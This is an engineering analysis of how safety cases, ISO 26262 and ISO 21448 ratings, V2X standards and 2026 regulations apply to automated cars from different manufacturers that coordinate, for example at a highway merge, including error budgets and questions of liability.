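Engineers decide how reliable a part must be through a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They write down what the function should do and apply guide words such as "no", "less", "late" and "reverse" to identify ways it could fail. Suppose the ramp car merges ahead because the highway car has declared that it will brake. Engineers would consider that the declaration might never arrive ("no"), or that the highway car might brake more gently than it declared ("less"), start braking too late ("late") or accelerate ("reverse"),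 which is the most dangerous failure.

They then combine the hazard with a driving situation and rate the result for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Pezzano, Dhurjati and colleagues (2022), in *Final version Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment and Functional Safety Concept*, set out the ISO 26262 classes in their analysis for ENSEMBLE, a European project on platoons of trucks from different makers. In simplified form:

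| Class | Severity | Exposure to the situation | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can |
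| 4 | (not used) | Almost every drive | (not used) |

ISO 26262 uses a table to convert the three classes into a rating, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower means QM (quality management), for which ordinary quality control is enough. If any class is 0, the event needs no ASIL.

For the merge, the ratings could be as follows:

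- **Severity:** Pezzano and colleagues cautiously assume S3 for any collision in their highway analysis.
- **Exposure:** A car that uses highways merges on almost every drive, which gives E4.
- **Controllability:** This class counts what people can do, so the ramp car's own software does not help. In the worked merge, the highway car ended up 15 metres behind the ramp car at 30 metres per second, which is half a second. Pezzano and colleagues allow an average attentive driver 1.55 seconds to react, so C3 seems right. If the highway car is driverless too, nobody is there to react.

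The total is 10, or ASIL D. This rating depends on judgement. ISO 26262 also lets engineers estimate exposure by duration, and a ten-second merge takes up 0.6% of a half-hour trip, which would give E2 and lower the rating to ASIL B. Frequency is the better measure here because a false declaration causes harm as soon as the merge begins, however short the merge is. The rating would also fall to B if the collision were a low-speed bump with only light injuries.

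How reliable the message must be depends on what the ramp car does with it. The two braking rows in the table follow Pezzano and colleagues, who assume that, for highway drivers following a truck, braking of up to 3 metres per second squared is C0 and braking between about 5 and 8 is C2.

| How the ramp car uses the declaration | What a false declaration can cause | Rating of that event | What the message must meet |
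|---|---|---|---|
| Only to slow down, at up to 3 m/s² | Needless gentle braking (S3, E4, C0) | None | QM |
| Only to slow down, at up to 8 m/s² | Needless hard braking (S3, E4, C2) | ASIL C | ASIL C |
| To choose a gap, which it enters only if its own worst-case check allows | A wasted approach | None | QM |
| To merge ahead with no other check | A collision (S3, E4, C3) | ASIL D | ASIL D |

In the third row, ASIL D moves to the ramp car's own sensors and worst-case check. ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a D requirement between two independent parts, for example as D and QM or as B and B. A manufacturer that wanted to relax its on-board check to B would also need a declaration developed to B, and could count it only if both cars formed one item.

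A design that only confirms the gap with sensors does not belong in the third row, because the ramp car would still rely on the highway car not to accelerate during the first 0.65 seconds of the worked merge.

ENSEMBLE's ratings for platoons also rise with reliance on the radio link. In one version, a driver stays responsible in every truck and the gaps are about 1.5 seconds. Only two of its 43 cases received an ASIL, one A and one B, both for unintended braking that could lead following traffic to hit the truck. In the other version, studied only in theory, the following trucks drive themselves 0.3 seconds apart. For this version, Pezzano and colleagues examined 208 cases and set 16 safety goals, ten of them at ASIL D. They concluded that the radio link would also need ASIL D. The shorter gaps and the lack of drivers both contribute to the higher ratings, so the comparison does not isolate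 the effect of the link.

The low ratings in the first version assume trained test drivers, who react faster than ordinary ones, because the analysis was mainly for a public demonstration. They also assume that the truck's braking system, developed to ASIL D, would never deliver more than 3.5 metres per second squared at the platooning software's request. A car that receives intent messages could use the same design, with a small, very reliable component limiting how hard any message can make the car brake. The messages could then come from much less reliable sources.

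### Analysing each vehicle and the group

Kochanthara and colleagues combine the two approaches instead of choosing between them:

1. Engineers analyse each type of vehicle as its own item, as ISO 26262 requires.
2. They analyse the group as a further item, with its own functions, hazards and safety goals.
3. They draw up a design for the group that uses only components found in the individual vehicles. Each safety requirement then belongs to a particular component of a particular vehicle.
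4. They check that no two requirements for the same component contradict each other. For example, one might demand a fault message from a broken sensor while another demands silence.
5. They search each vehicle's software for known safety measures that would meet each requirement, such as a regular signal showing that the radio link still works.

The researchers applied this to a platooning prototype built on the Renault Twizy, a small two-seat electric car. They identified 57 hazards and combined them with driving situations to get 340 hazardous events. These led to 25 safety goals and 31 requirements, 15 of which came only from the analysis of the group. The prototype met six of the 31, three from each analysis, and its four designers agreed with that finding.

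The 15 extra requirements are good evidence that single-vehicle analysis can miss requirements, but "almost half" probably overstates how many. The researchers had divided the description of the platoon into vehicle functions and group functions before they began, so they were unlikely to find the same requirement twice. A careful engineer who analysed only the follower might also have asked what happens when the leader's messages are wrong. The group requirements were less critical on average, with five of 15 at ASIL D compared with 12 of 16 for the single vehicle. Because the prototype was unfinished, the low number of requirements it met is weak evidence about the method.

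Kochanthara and colleagues expect the method to work across brands if every manufacturer supplies its functional architecture, a description of what each component does and how the components interact. They tested it on one design from one project, so the test does not show whether competing manufacturers would share theirs. The method does not cover deliberate attacks.

### When nothing has broken

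Suppose the highway car declares that it will brake because a slow truck is ahead. The truck then leaves the lane, and the highway car speeds up again. Every sensor, processor and radio has worked correctly, so ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, does not apply. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard, which arises without a malfunction. ISO published it in 2022, eleven years after the first edition of ISO 26262, according to the timeline in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025).

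Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are situations that expose a weakness in a design that works as built. The truck leaving the lane is one example. Engineers judge whether the resulting risk is acceptable and, if not, improve the design or restrict where the function may operate. They must also search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of yet, and keep looking once the vehicles are on the road. ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL.

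To prevent harm from a wrong intent, the highway car's manufacturer could make the car keep to its declared bounds for a minimum time unless it has to brake in an emergency. Alternatively, the ramp car's manufacturer could assume that any declaration may change immediately. A more reliable radio would not solve the problem, because it would still deliver the highway car's outdated plan.

Assessing each vehicle separately is a problem here too, because two cars that are safe enough alone may not be safe enough together. Two companies whose cars interpret "slow down" differently could both complete their own assessments without finding the mismatch. They would find it only if each treated the other's conventions as a possible triggering condition.

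### What a receiver needs to know about a sender

5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, published two reports on these questions in February 2025. Its *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) keeps the ISO 26262 item but extends it beyond one vehicle to networks, roadside sensors and other cars, on the grounds that people still experience the function as something their vehicle does. This settles the terminology but leaves open who owns the item.

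The report analyses a cooperative lane change in which one car declares its manoeuvre, other cars agree to support it, and the first car confirms that it will start. The declaration may be wrong, a supporting car may misinterpret it or overstate its own abilities, and the first car may draw the wrong conclusion from the replies. Errors in timing or position can undermine every step. These errors affect safety most when the supporting car relies only on messages, and less when it checks with its own sensors and can stop the manoeuvre at any time.

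According to 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025), a shorter companion paper, a receiver can justify trusting the data only if it knows what the sender uses the data for, how accurate it is, and how the sender's manufacturer developed and maintains the system that produces it. For example, a sensor mounted for adaptive cruise control may measure the speed of vehicles ahead well but have blind spots to the side. Another car that used its data to keep its lane could be misled, even though the sensor works well for its original purpose.

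Sending all this evidence with every message would overload the radio channel and could reveal a vehicle's identity or its manufacturer's trade secrets. Manufacturers may also not want to be liable for it. 5GAA therefore suggests dividing the evidence by how often it changes:

| Evidence | Example | How the receiver would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The ASIL to which the manufacturer developed a component | A certificate issued when the authorities approve the vehicle, sent at first contact |
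| Changes slowly | Whether the sender is inside its operational design domain | A special message whenever this changes |
| Changes quickly | The accuracy of a position | Included with the data each time |

A car would have to repeat the first exchange whenever it changed its radio identity for privacy. 5GAA also prefers that a faulty sender keep transmitting and report its condition, because a receiver cannot tell deliberate silence from a lost message. A request and reply takes longer than a broadcast, but the sender learns how the receiver will use the data and can decline.

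These proposals work better for measurements than for plans. A certificate could show that the highway car's planner meets ASIL B, but not that the car will brake. To judge whether it will brake, the ramp car would need to know something about the internal state of the highway car's software, such as how close it is to choosing a different plan. 5GAA lists the format and the responsible standards body for this kind of data as unknown. It also leaves responsibility with the vehicle that acts, so the ramp car's manufacturer would still be accountable for the car entering the gap.

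### Standards for automated driving and AI

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is the standard most directly about safety cases. It requires a company to argue, with evidence, that its autonomous product is acceptably safe and to have independent assessors check the result, but it sets no tests or pass marks. The argument must cover a long list of topics, including data and networking, so a company whose cars use V2X would have to address lost and false messages. But the argument concerns one company's product, and UL 4600 does not appear to set out how two companies could share an argument.

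Among ISO's newer documents, ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. PAS 8800 would apply to a learned predictor or a language model that negotiates on a car's behalf. Neither document seems to address networks that learn to cooperate with each other, where one network's behaviour depends on how its partner was trained.

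Work specifically on cooperation is at an earlier stage. 5GAA notes that an ETSI group is preparing a report on functional safety for V2X, and recommends taking its own proposals to the committees for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ETSI's (2024) study of manoeuvre coordination includes functional safety and security among its potential requirements. iTeh Standards' *Road infrastructure* describes a European framework that divides roles between roadside equipment and vehicles and includes principles for redundancy. This makes it more relevant to systems like CoSafe than to two cars coordinating at a ramp.

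### The law in December 2026

No major jurisdiction appears to have a rule on how automated vehicles from different manufacturers must coordinate. Demands for a safety case are becoming common.

| Jurisdiction | Main rule | Status | Safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | A Global Technical Regulation and draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Approved by the UN vehicle forum in June 2026; No. 185 not yet in force | Yes |
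| European Union | Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | An audited safety concept, which is similar |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; full implementation planned for 2027 | Not in the Act itself |
| United States | Federal motor vehicle safety standards | In force | No |
| China | GB 44721:2026 | Published; applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 | Probably |

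The UN rules matter most because other countries are likely to copy them. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum adopted them on 24 June, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two treaties. The UN Regulation is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

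A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries in the first treaty six months to object to Regulation No. 185. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects it to enter into force that month.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, says the draft relies on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. A session report in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, likewise describes less emphasis on pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in service. The safety case must show that the system can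 safely perform the entire driving task, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

This requirement favours treating each vehicle separately, since a manufacturer has to show that its own system can drive. In May 2026 the UN working group put "connectivity considerations" on its list of subjects that the original versions of the texts do not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and asked for three more years to continue its work.

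Under EU rules (European Commission, 2022), an authority approves a vehicle design before sale, a process called type approval. The manufacturer documents its safety concept and the authority assesses it. Each approval covers one manufacturer's vehicle type, so nobody is responsible for approving a combination of two types.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and requires safety principles at least as demanding as the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Act defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously when its own equipment controls it. This definition covers a car whose own system chooses how to respond to a message. It fits less clearly if a roadside unit prescribes the car's trajectory, so prescriptive cooperation might need further rules.

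In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, none of which requires a safety case. In 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring new cars to send each other status messages giving their position and speed, but not their intent. It withdrew the proposal in 2023. The American delegation announced in January 2026 that it would publish the UN draft for public comment. A country that votes for a Global Technical Regulation must start its own process for considering the rule, but does not have to adopt it.

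China's standard is mandatory for cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs gives its publication date as 30 July 2026 and states that it will extend to all vehicle types from July 2028. In January the Chinese delegation told the UN that its national rule would build on the UN draft and add more detail, so the standard probably includes a safety case. The published fallback requirements concern a single vehicle. When a Level 4 system can no longer drive, it must be able to change lane and stop in a safe area or at the roadside, or stop in its own lane if the failure is severe. A ramp car that loses its partner halfway through a merge may have no room to reach a safe area or the roadside, and stopping in its lane would put it in the path of the traffic behind.

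## What a safety case for coordinated vehicles has to show

More and more countries require the maker of an automated car to present a safety case, but the case covers only that maker's car. When two cars coordinate, each relies on the other, and the case has to justify that reliance too. This section sketches such a case for the merge. The ramp car enters ahead because the highway car has declared that it will not accelerate. The ramp car checks this with its own sensors while merging, and drops behind if the highway car accelerates.

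### Claims, argument, evidence and doubts

SCSC's *The Open Safety Case Framework* divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence such as tests and analyses, and an argument that connects the two. One claim for the merge is that the ramp car notices a broken declaration soon enough. The evidence might be reaction times from a dry test track. The argument then needs reasons to expect those times to hold on a wet highway, and this step is often weaker than the evidence.

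A safety case also needs to record the reasons it might be wrong, which *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls defeaters. It recommends actively searching for them, because people who write a safety case tend to notice what supports it. Engineers can refute a defeater, change the system so that it no longer matters, or keep it as a residual doubt that somebody has to accept. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a claim that monitoring will detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day. The example treats the remaining doubt as minor because it is only about how quickly detection would happen. When vehicles merge, however, a doubt about half a second can decide whether the safety case holds.

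Some engineers measure confidence in a safety case by counting how many defeaters, or doubts about the case, they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score written as 5|7, meaning five of seven defeaters are resolved. The score does not reflect how much confidence each one adds, so resolving five trivial doubts gives the same score as resolving five serious ones.

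In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) divide the arguments in a safety case into those about the product, the process that developed it, compliance with standards and laws, the context, and the soundness of the case itself. In a coordinated merge, the highway car is part of the ramp car's context, so most of the objections below concern the other car.

### Each car stays safe if intent is missing or wrong

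The safety case already has good evidence for situations where no intent is declared, because the ramp car then runs its worst-case check. Tests in which only one car has a radio would complete this evidence.

Wrong intent is harder to handle. 5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications* (2021) analyses remote driving, in which a person in a control centre steers the car. It suggests that wrong control information needs only ordinary quality management if the car's own sensors still work and can check it. If they have failed or degraded, the rating rises to ASIL D. The same reasoning gives the best objection to this claim at a merge, because a declaration is most useful where a noise barrier or a truck hides the highway car, and there the ramp car cannot check it. The simplest answer is to forbid the ramp car from relying on a declaration until it can see the sender, but this rules out some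 of the most useful cases.

Even a car that ignores messages makes assumptions about other road users. For a car turning into a road, the European Commission's 2022 regulation allows for approaching traffic that reacts within 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared. A driver looking at a phone may neither react in time nor brake. The safety case has to list every assumption of this kind.

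### Sender and receiver mean the same thing by a message

Let *S* be the set of motions that the highway car's software allows itself after it sends a message, and *R* the set that the ramp car plans for. The two cars understand the message in the same way, as far as safety is concerned, if

$$S\subseteq R$$

Suppose the highway car declares a top speed of 25 metres per second. Its maker treats this as a target with a tolerance of half a metre per second, but the ramp car's maker treats it as a hard limit. After three seconds, the highway car may be 1.5 metres further along than the ramp car allowed for. This error is small, but the makers could also disagree about the word "yield", which could mean anything from easing off to a full stop.

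To support the claim, the two makers could run the same few thousand situations through both programs and compare the sets they produce. SAE and ETSI message formats specify how a car encodes a number, but not always what sending that number commits the car to. 5GAA (2025) suggests that manufacturers, road operators, approval bodies and regulators agree on a catalogue of the contexts in which data are trustworthy, but notes that someone would first have to standardise it.

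The strongest objection is that nobody can write down *S* for a neural-network planner, because engineers can only observe what it does in the situations they try. A hard limit inside the highway car that stops the planner from leaving the declared bounds, except to brake, would let engineers set *S* by design. This is a good reason to prefer numerical bounds to sentences or learned codes.

### The rate of wrong intent is known

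Nobody has measured how often cars depart from the intent they declare, though it would be easy to do if each car logged what it declared and what it then did. If the true rate is 1%, about 38,000 declarations are enough to estimate it to within a tenth of a percentage point. At eight declarations an hour each, 100 cars would send that many in two days of continuous driving.

Existing simulations and track tests give the sender almost no chance to be wrong. The overturned intentions at Fan's simulated intersection suggest that learned planners may do much worse than 1%.

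A maker could also improve its rate by declaring wider bounds, without improving its cars. A declaration that allows anything from an emergency stop to full acceleration is never wrong, but it is useless. The rate therefore means little unless the maker also reports how wide the declared bounds are.

An average error rate can also hide much higher rates in particular situations. Suppose 5% of merges happen near a lane closure, where 10% of declarations turn out wrong, and the rate elsewhere is about 0.5%. The overall rate is then about 1%, even though it is 10% for cars merging near the closure. The safety case would need separate rates for the situations that matter, but the most important ones may not have been identified yet.

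### The ramp car detects a broken declaration in time to fall back

Suppose the highway car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared after declaring that it won't, and the ramp car's radar measures its speed ten times a second with a typical error of 0.1 metres per second. An alarm set at 0.3 metres per second above the declared speed sounds after 0.15 seconds. But random measurement error alone would trigger it in about 4% of three-second merges, and each false alarm makes the ramp car brake hard needlessly. An alarm set at 0.5 metres per second above the declared speed sounds after 0.25 seconds and goes off falsely in roughly one merge in 100,000.

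Braking also adds delay. The European Commission's regulation assumes that an automated car takes 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking and 0.3 seconds to reach full force. That build-up has about the same effect as another 0.15 seconds without braking, which brings the total delay to 0.5 seconds.

| Limit in the worked merge | Time from the start |
|---|---|
| Last moment to brake at 8 m/s² and stop before the conflict zone | 0.65 s |
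| Last moment if the car can brake at only 6 m/s² | 0.24 s |
| How long the highway car must keep its promise | 1.05 s |

With the stronger brakes, the ramp car can still stop short of the zone if the promise is broken within the first 0.15 seconds. If the promise is broken after 1.05 seconds, the ramp car can leave the zone before the highway car arrives. Between those times, it can do neither. The same EU regulation assumes braking of at most 6 metres per second squared, and at that rate the ramp car could not stop short even if the promise were broken immediately.

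So this claim is false for the merge as described, which starts 60 metres from the zone. The maker can start the exchange earlier or use the opportunistic strategy, which needs no promise. Either way, the maker has to show on a track, in rain and with worn tyres, that the whole chain from radar to brakes responds within the time left. Published tests cover late messages much better than broken promises.

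### The group has no unsafe or stuck joint state

Proving that each car is safe does not prove that the pair is safe, as Wang and colleagues found when they let each car that CoSafe had flagged choose its own path.

For a negotiation with fixed messages, engineers can list the joint states and check them all. In the lane-change protocol, each car is in one of three states (awareness, negotiation or execution), so two cars have nine joint states and ten cars have 59,049, few enough for a computer to check easily. In one of the nine, the first car is executing while the second has gone back to awareness, as happened when a cancelled agreement left a car waiting for a gap that would never open. The evidence should show that the cars leave every such state within a fixed time, even when messages go missing. CoSafe is meant to do the same in real traffic, but its designers have published no proof.

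The two halves of the claim, avoiding crashes and continuing to move, conflict because cars that all stop satisfy only the first. 5GAA's 2021 paper accepts that fallbacks improve safety but reduce availability, and warns that the market will reject a vehicle that keeps slowing or stopping because of communication failures. The case therefore needs numerical limits on how often a group may get stuck as well as how often it may crash. Human drivers add to the difficulty because the list of states doesn't include them.

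### The case covers unfamiliar partners and software updates

If each of the five manufacturers in the earlier example releases a new software version every month to replace the oldest of its three, each release creates 15 new pairings, including the one with itself. The 60 releases in a year create 900 new pairings. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each pairing would take 2.7 million runs a year without a failure. Those runs would take 26 years on one test track, so only simulation is fast enough.

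Regulators are looking for ways to avoid re-approving every model update. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system to a UN working group, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would instead check how a company manages its data, model development, validation and changes. This is sensible for one company's own car but does little for coordination, because a well-run process at one company cannot show how its updated model will behave with a competitor's.

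Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework Report 2.0* (2020), written for British vehicle trials, is a better model for the paperwork. A trial keeps one safety case as it moves from a closed track to public roads and adds evidence to it at each stage. The case also includes a section on change control. A safety case for merging could be built up in the same way and include a dated list of the partner versions it covers.

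The ramp car could then use declarations only from versions on its list and treat every other car as if it had no radio. But a competitor can change its software without telling anyone. If testing a new version takes a month and a new version arrives every month, the cars on the road will usually be running software that is not on the list. The version number would also help to identify the car, which works against the privacy rules for V2X.

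### The manufacturers monitor the cars in service

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives ten hours a day, and coordination may cause at most one crash per 10 million driving hours. A fleet at that limit would have one such crash every 2.7 years on average. If an update tripled the risk, the company might still wait a year for the first crash. At this level of safety, crashes are too rare to serve as an early warning.

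Broken declarations are far more common. At 7.8 coordinations an hour, with 1% involving a broken declaration, the same fleet would log about 780 broken declarations a day, so a jump after an update would show within hours. Other useful measures are how long the ramp car took to notice each broken declaration and how much room it had left.

Regulators want indicators like these. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report safety-relevant events, according to Sidley. In October the European Commission told the UN group about tests of such indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes (GlobalAutoRegs). Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and time to collision scored 0.832.

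Those indicators describe one car and its surroundings, but none measures whether a partner vehicle did what it declared. Practice also lags behind the rules. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) states that in-use safety assessment "remains conceptual, not yet operational". An indicator can also stop tracking the risk it is meant to measure. If cars learn to brake early whenever a declaration looks doubtful, close calls will fall while rear-end collisions rise.

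### An error budget for the merge

How good do the checks and the fallback have to be? The following budget is illustrative. It takes 7.8 coordinations per vehicle-hour from the lane-change simulations with shared intent, assumes that 1% of declarations are wrong, and allows one crash in 10 million hours. Wrong intent then occurs 0.078 times an hour, and the share of those cases in which the checks and the fallback may both fail is

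$$p_{\max}=\frac{10^{-7}}{7.8\times 0.01}\approx 1.3\times10^{-6}$$

or 1.3 in a million. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with failure-free trials alone takes about 2.3 million wrong-intent cases.

The crash limit takes its value from a European Commission regulation, which gives 10<sup>−7</sup> fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. The budget is stricter than this criterion because it counts every crash, but looser because it lets coordination use up the entire allowance. The table shows how much these choices matter.

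| Assumption | Both may fail in | Clean wrong-intent cases needed | Clean hours needed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.3 in a million | 2.3 million | 30 million |
| Only 0.1% of declarations are wrong | 13 in a million | 230,000 | 30 million |
| Coordination may use a tenth of the limit | 0.13 in a million | 23 million | 300 million |
| The limit covers only fatal crashes, and 1 crash in 100 is fatal | 130 in a million | 23,000 | 300,000 |

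More accurate declarations of intent leave the checks with fewer errors to catch, but they don't shorten a road trial of the checks, because the errors needed to test them also occur less often. Fault injection removes the wait by making every declaration wrong, but 2.3 million five-minute runs would still take 22 years of continuous testing on one track.

The last row, which I expect a company would argue for, depends entirely on the claim that only 1 crash in 100 kills someone. That claim is hard to defend for highway merges at 25 metres per second.

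### Why multiplying the probabilities misleads

Testing the checks and the fallback separately seems to require far fewer trials. If the checks miss 1 wrong declaration in 1,000, the fallback fails 1 time in 1,000, and the two failures are independent, both fail together once in a million, which is within the allowed rate. About 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support the two 1-in-1,000 figures, or 6,000 trials in all instead of 2.3 million.

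The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose that in 1% of merges heavy spray blinds the radar and the road is slick, so that the checks and the fallback each fail 5% of the time. In the other 99% each fails about 0.05% of the time. Both still average 1 in 1,000, and trials of each one separately would look exactly as before. Together they now fail in

$$0.01\times0.05^2+0.99\times0.0005^2\approx 2.5\times10^{-5}$$

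of cases, or about 1 in 40,000. That is 25 times the product and 20 times the budget, and nearly all of it comes from the rare wet merges.

Spray is only one possible shared cause of failure. The check and the fallback may use the same radar, clock or map, and both cars may run the same supplier's predictor. A shared cause can also affect the declared intent, if the weather that blinds the ramp car's sensors also makes the highway car change its plan.

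The safety case has to show how often the fallback fails when the checks have already failed. Switching the checks off and testing the fallback on a dry day would not measure this, because the test leaves out the spray that would have defeated the checks and may also impair the fallback. The trials have to recreate such shared causes, so someone has to identify them first.

It would help if the check and the fallback used different sensors, or if the fallback needed no sensing at all, such as a braking profile the car computed before it committed. The case for independence would then rest on the design, which an assessor can inspect, and trials could be used to find shared causes of failure that the designers overlooked. I don't see how trials alone could establish independence.

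### Who owns the case when the makers differ

Zenzic's framework assigns responsibility for the safety case to the organisation with the most control over the trial and the best understanding of the technology. When cars from two makers meet at a merge, no single company fits that description, because each maker controls its own car and understands the other's poorly.

European law seems to place responsibility on the manufacturer of the car that acts. Under the 2022 regulation, the manufacturer that requests approval is responsible for its system's safety throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) goes further for automated valet parking, making the manufacturer solely responsible for meeting the requirements even when third parties are involved. In this kind of parking, a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h, sometimes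 with help from sensors in the car park. Any outside information the car relies on must be available, compatible and secure while it is parking.

That is the nearest thing in EU vehicle law to a rule for coordination, and it works because a carmaker can choose which car parks to serve. It can't choose which cars will be on the highway. Thirty manufacturers would need 435 separate contracts to cover every pair, so a single agreement that all of them sign is the only practical form. It might contain terms like these:

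| Subject | Possible term for the merge |
|---|---|
| Meaning | "No acceleration" commits the sender for two seconds, and it may brake at any time |
| Reliability | At most 1 declaration in 1,000 broken, reported separately for busy ramps and roadworks |
| Updates | Thirty days' notice of a release that changes how the car keeps its declarations |
| Records | Each car stores its messages and plans for 30 seconds on either side of a conflict |
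| Cost | The sender pays a share of the damage if it broke a declaration that was still valid |

No such agreement seems to exist. The ramp car's maker could use one as a module of its own safety case, with the highway car's maker supplying the evidence. Zenzic found that test tracks preferred accepting safety cases to approving them, since they may lack the competence to assess everything. A carmaker reading a rival's evidence would have much the same problem, so an independent assessor would probably have to look at both makers' evidence.

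Shared records matter because each company would otherwise have only part of the information about a fault. The ramp car's log contains the declaration it received, but only the highway car's log contains the reason the plan changed. If five makers have equal shares of the traffic, a fault that needs one particular brand on the ramp and another on the highway can appear in at most 4% of merges, so neither company would see it often. The UN rules require cars to store safety-related data in standard formats, and a UN working group set up a task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Companies still have a reason not to share their logs, because the logs can be used as evidence against them.

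Liability also shapes what cars declare. If the car acting on a declaration always pays for a crash, the sender has little reason to keep its declarations accurate. If the sender always pays, it will declare very wide bounds or nothing. Splitting the cost seems best. It works better for a promise not to accelerate than for a promise to brake, since a sender almost never has to accelerate in an emergency.

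Dividing responsibility is difficult even within one car. A British paper from October 2026 considers approving a driving system separately from its vehicle, and lists unclear legal responsibility and withheld information among the challenges (GlobalAutoRegs). The company that makes the driving system and the one that makes the vehicle would at least have a contract with each other, which the makers of two coordinating vehicles may not.

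### Published frameworks in 2025 and 2026

No published safety case for coordination between different makers' cars appears to exist. The closest work comes from European research projects. *SUNRISE* (2026) presents a framework for connected, cooperative and automated vehicles, with a fixed process for producing and assessing safety evidence. *Safety Validation of Connected Autonomous Driving Systems in Urban Intersections* (2026) applies that framework to city junctions. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *Continuous safety assurance framework for connected, cooperative and automated vehicles* (2026) describes a second project, CERTAIN, which includes V2X links, in-service monitoring and over-the-air updates. These frameworks organise the evidence but do not settle what one company may assume about another's car.

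General methods for building safety cases have advanced more than methods for judging them. The University of York offers reusable argument patterns for autonomous systems in complex environments, and *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines the two standards named in its title. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) finds that systematic ways of assessing a finished case "remain underdeveloped", and proposes comparing each argument with cases that experts have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case. For coordination, there is no reviewed case to compare with.

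A UN document of November 2026 explains how to structure a safety case under the new rules (GlobalAutoRegs). In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on topics for its own planned guidance. The topics include safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, but not cooperation between vehicles.
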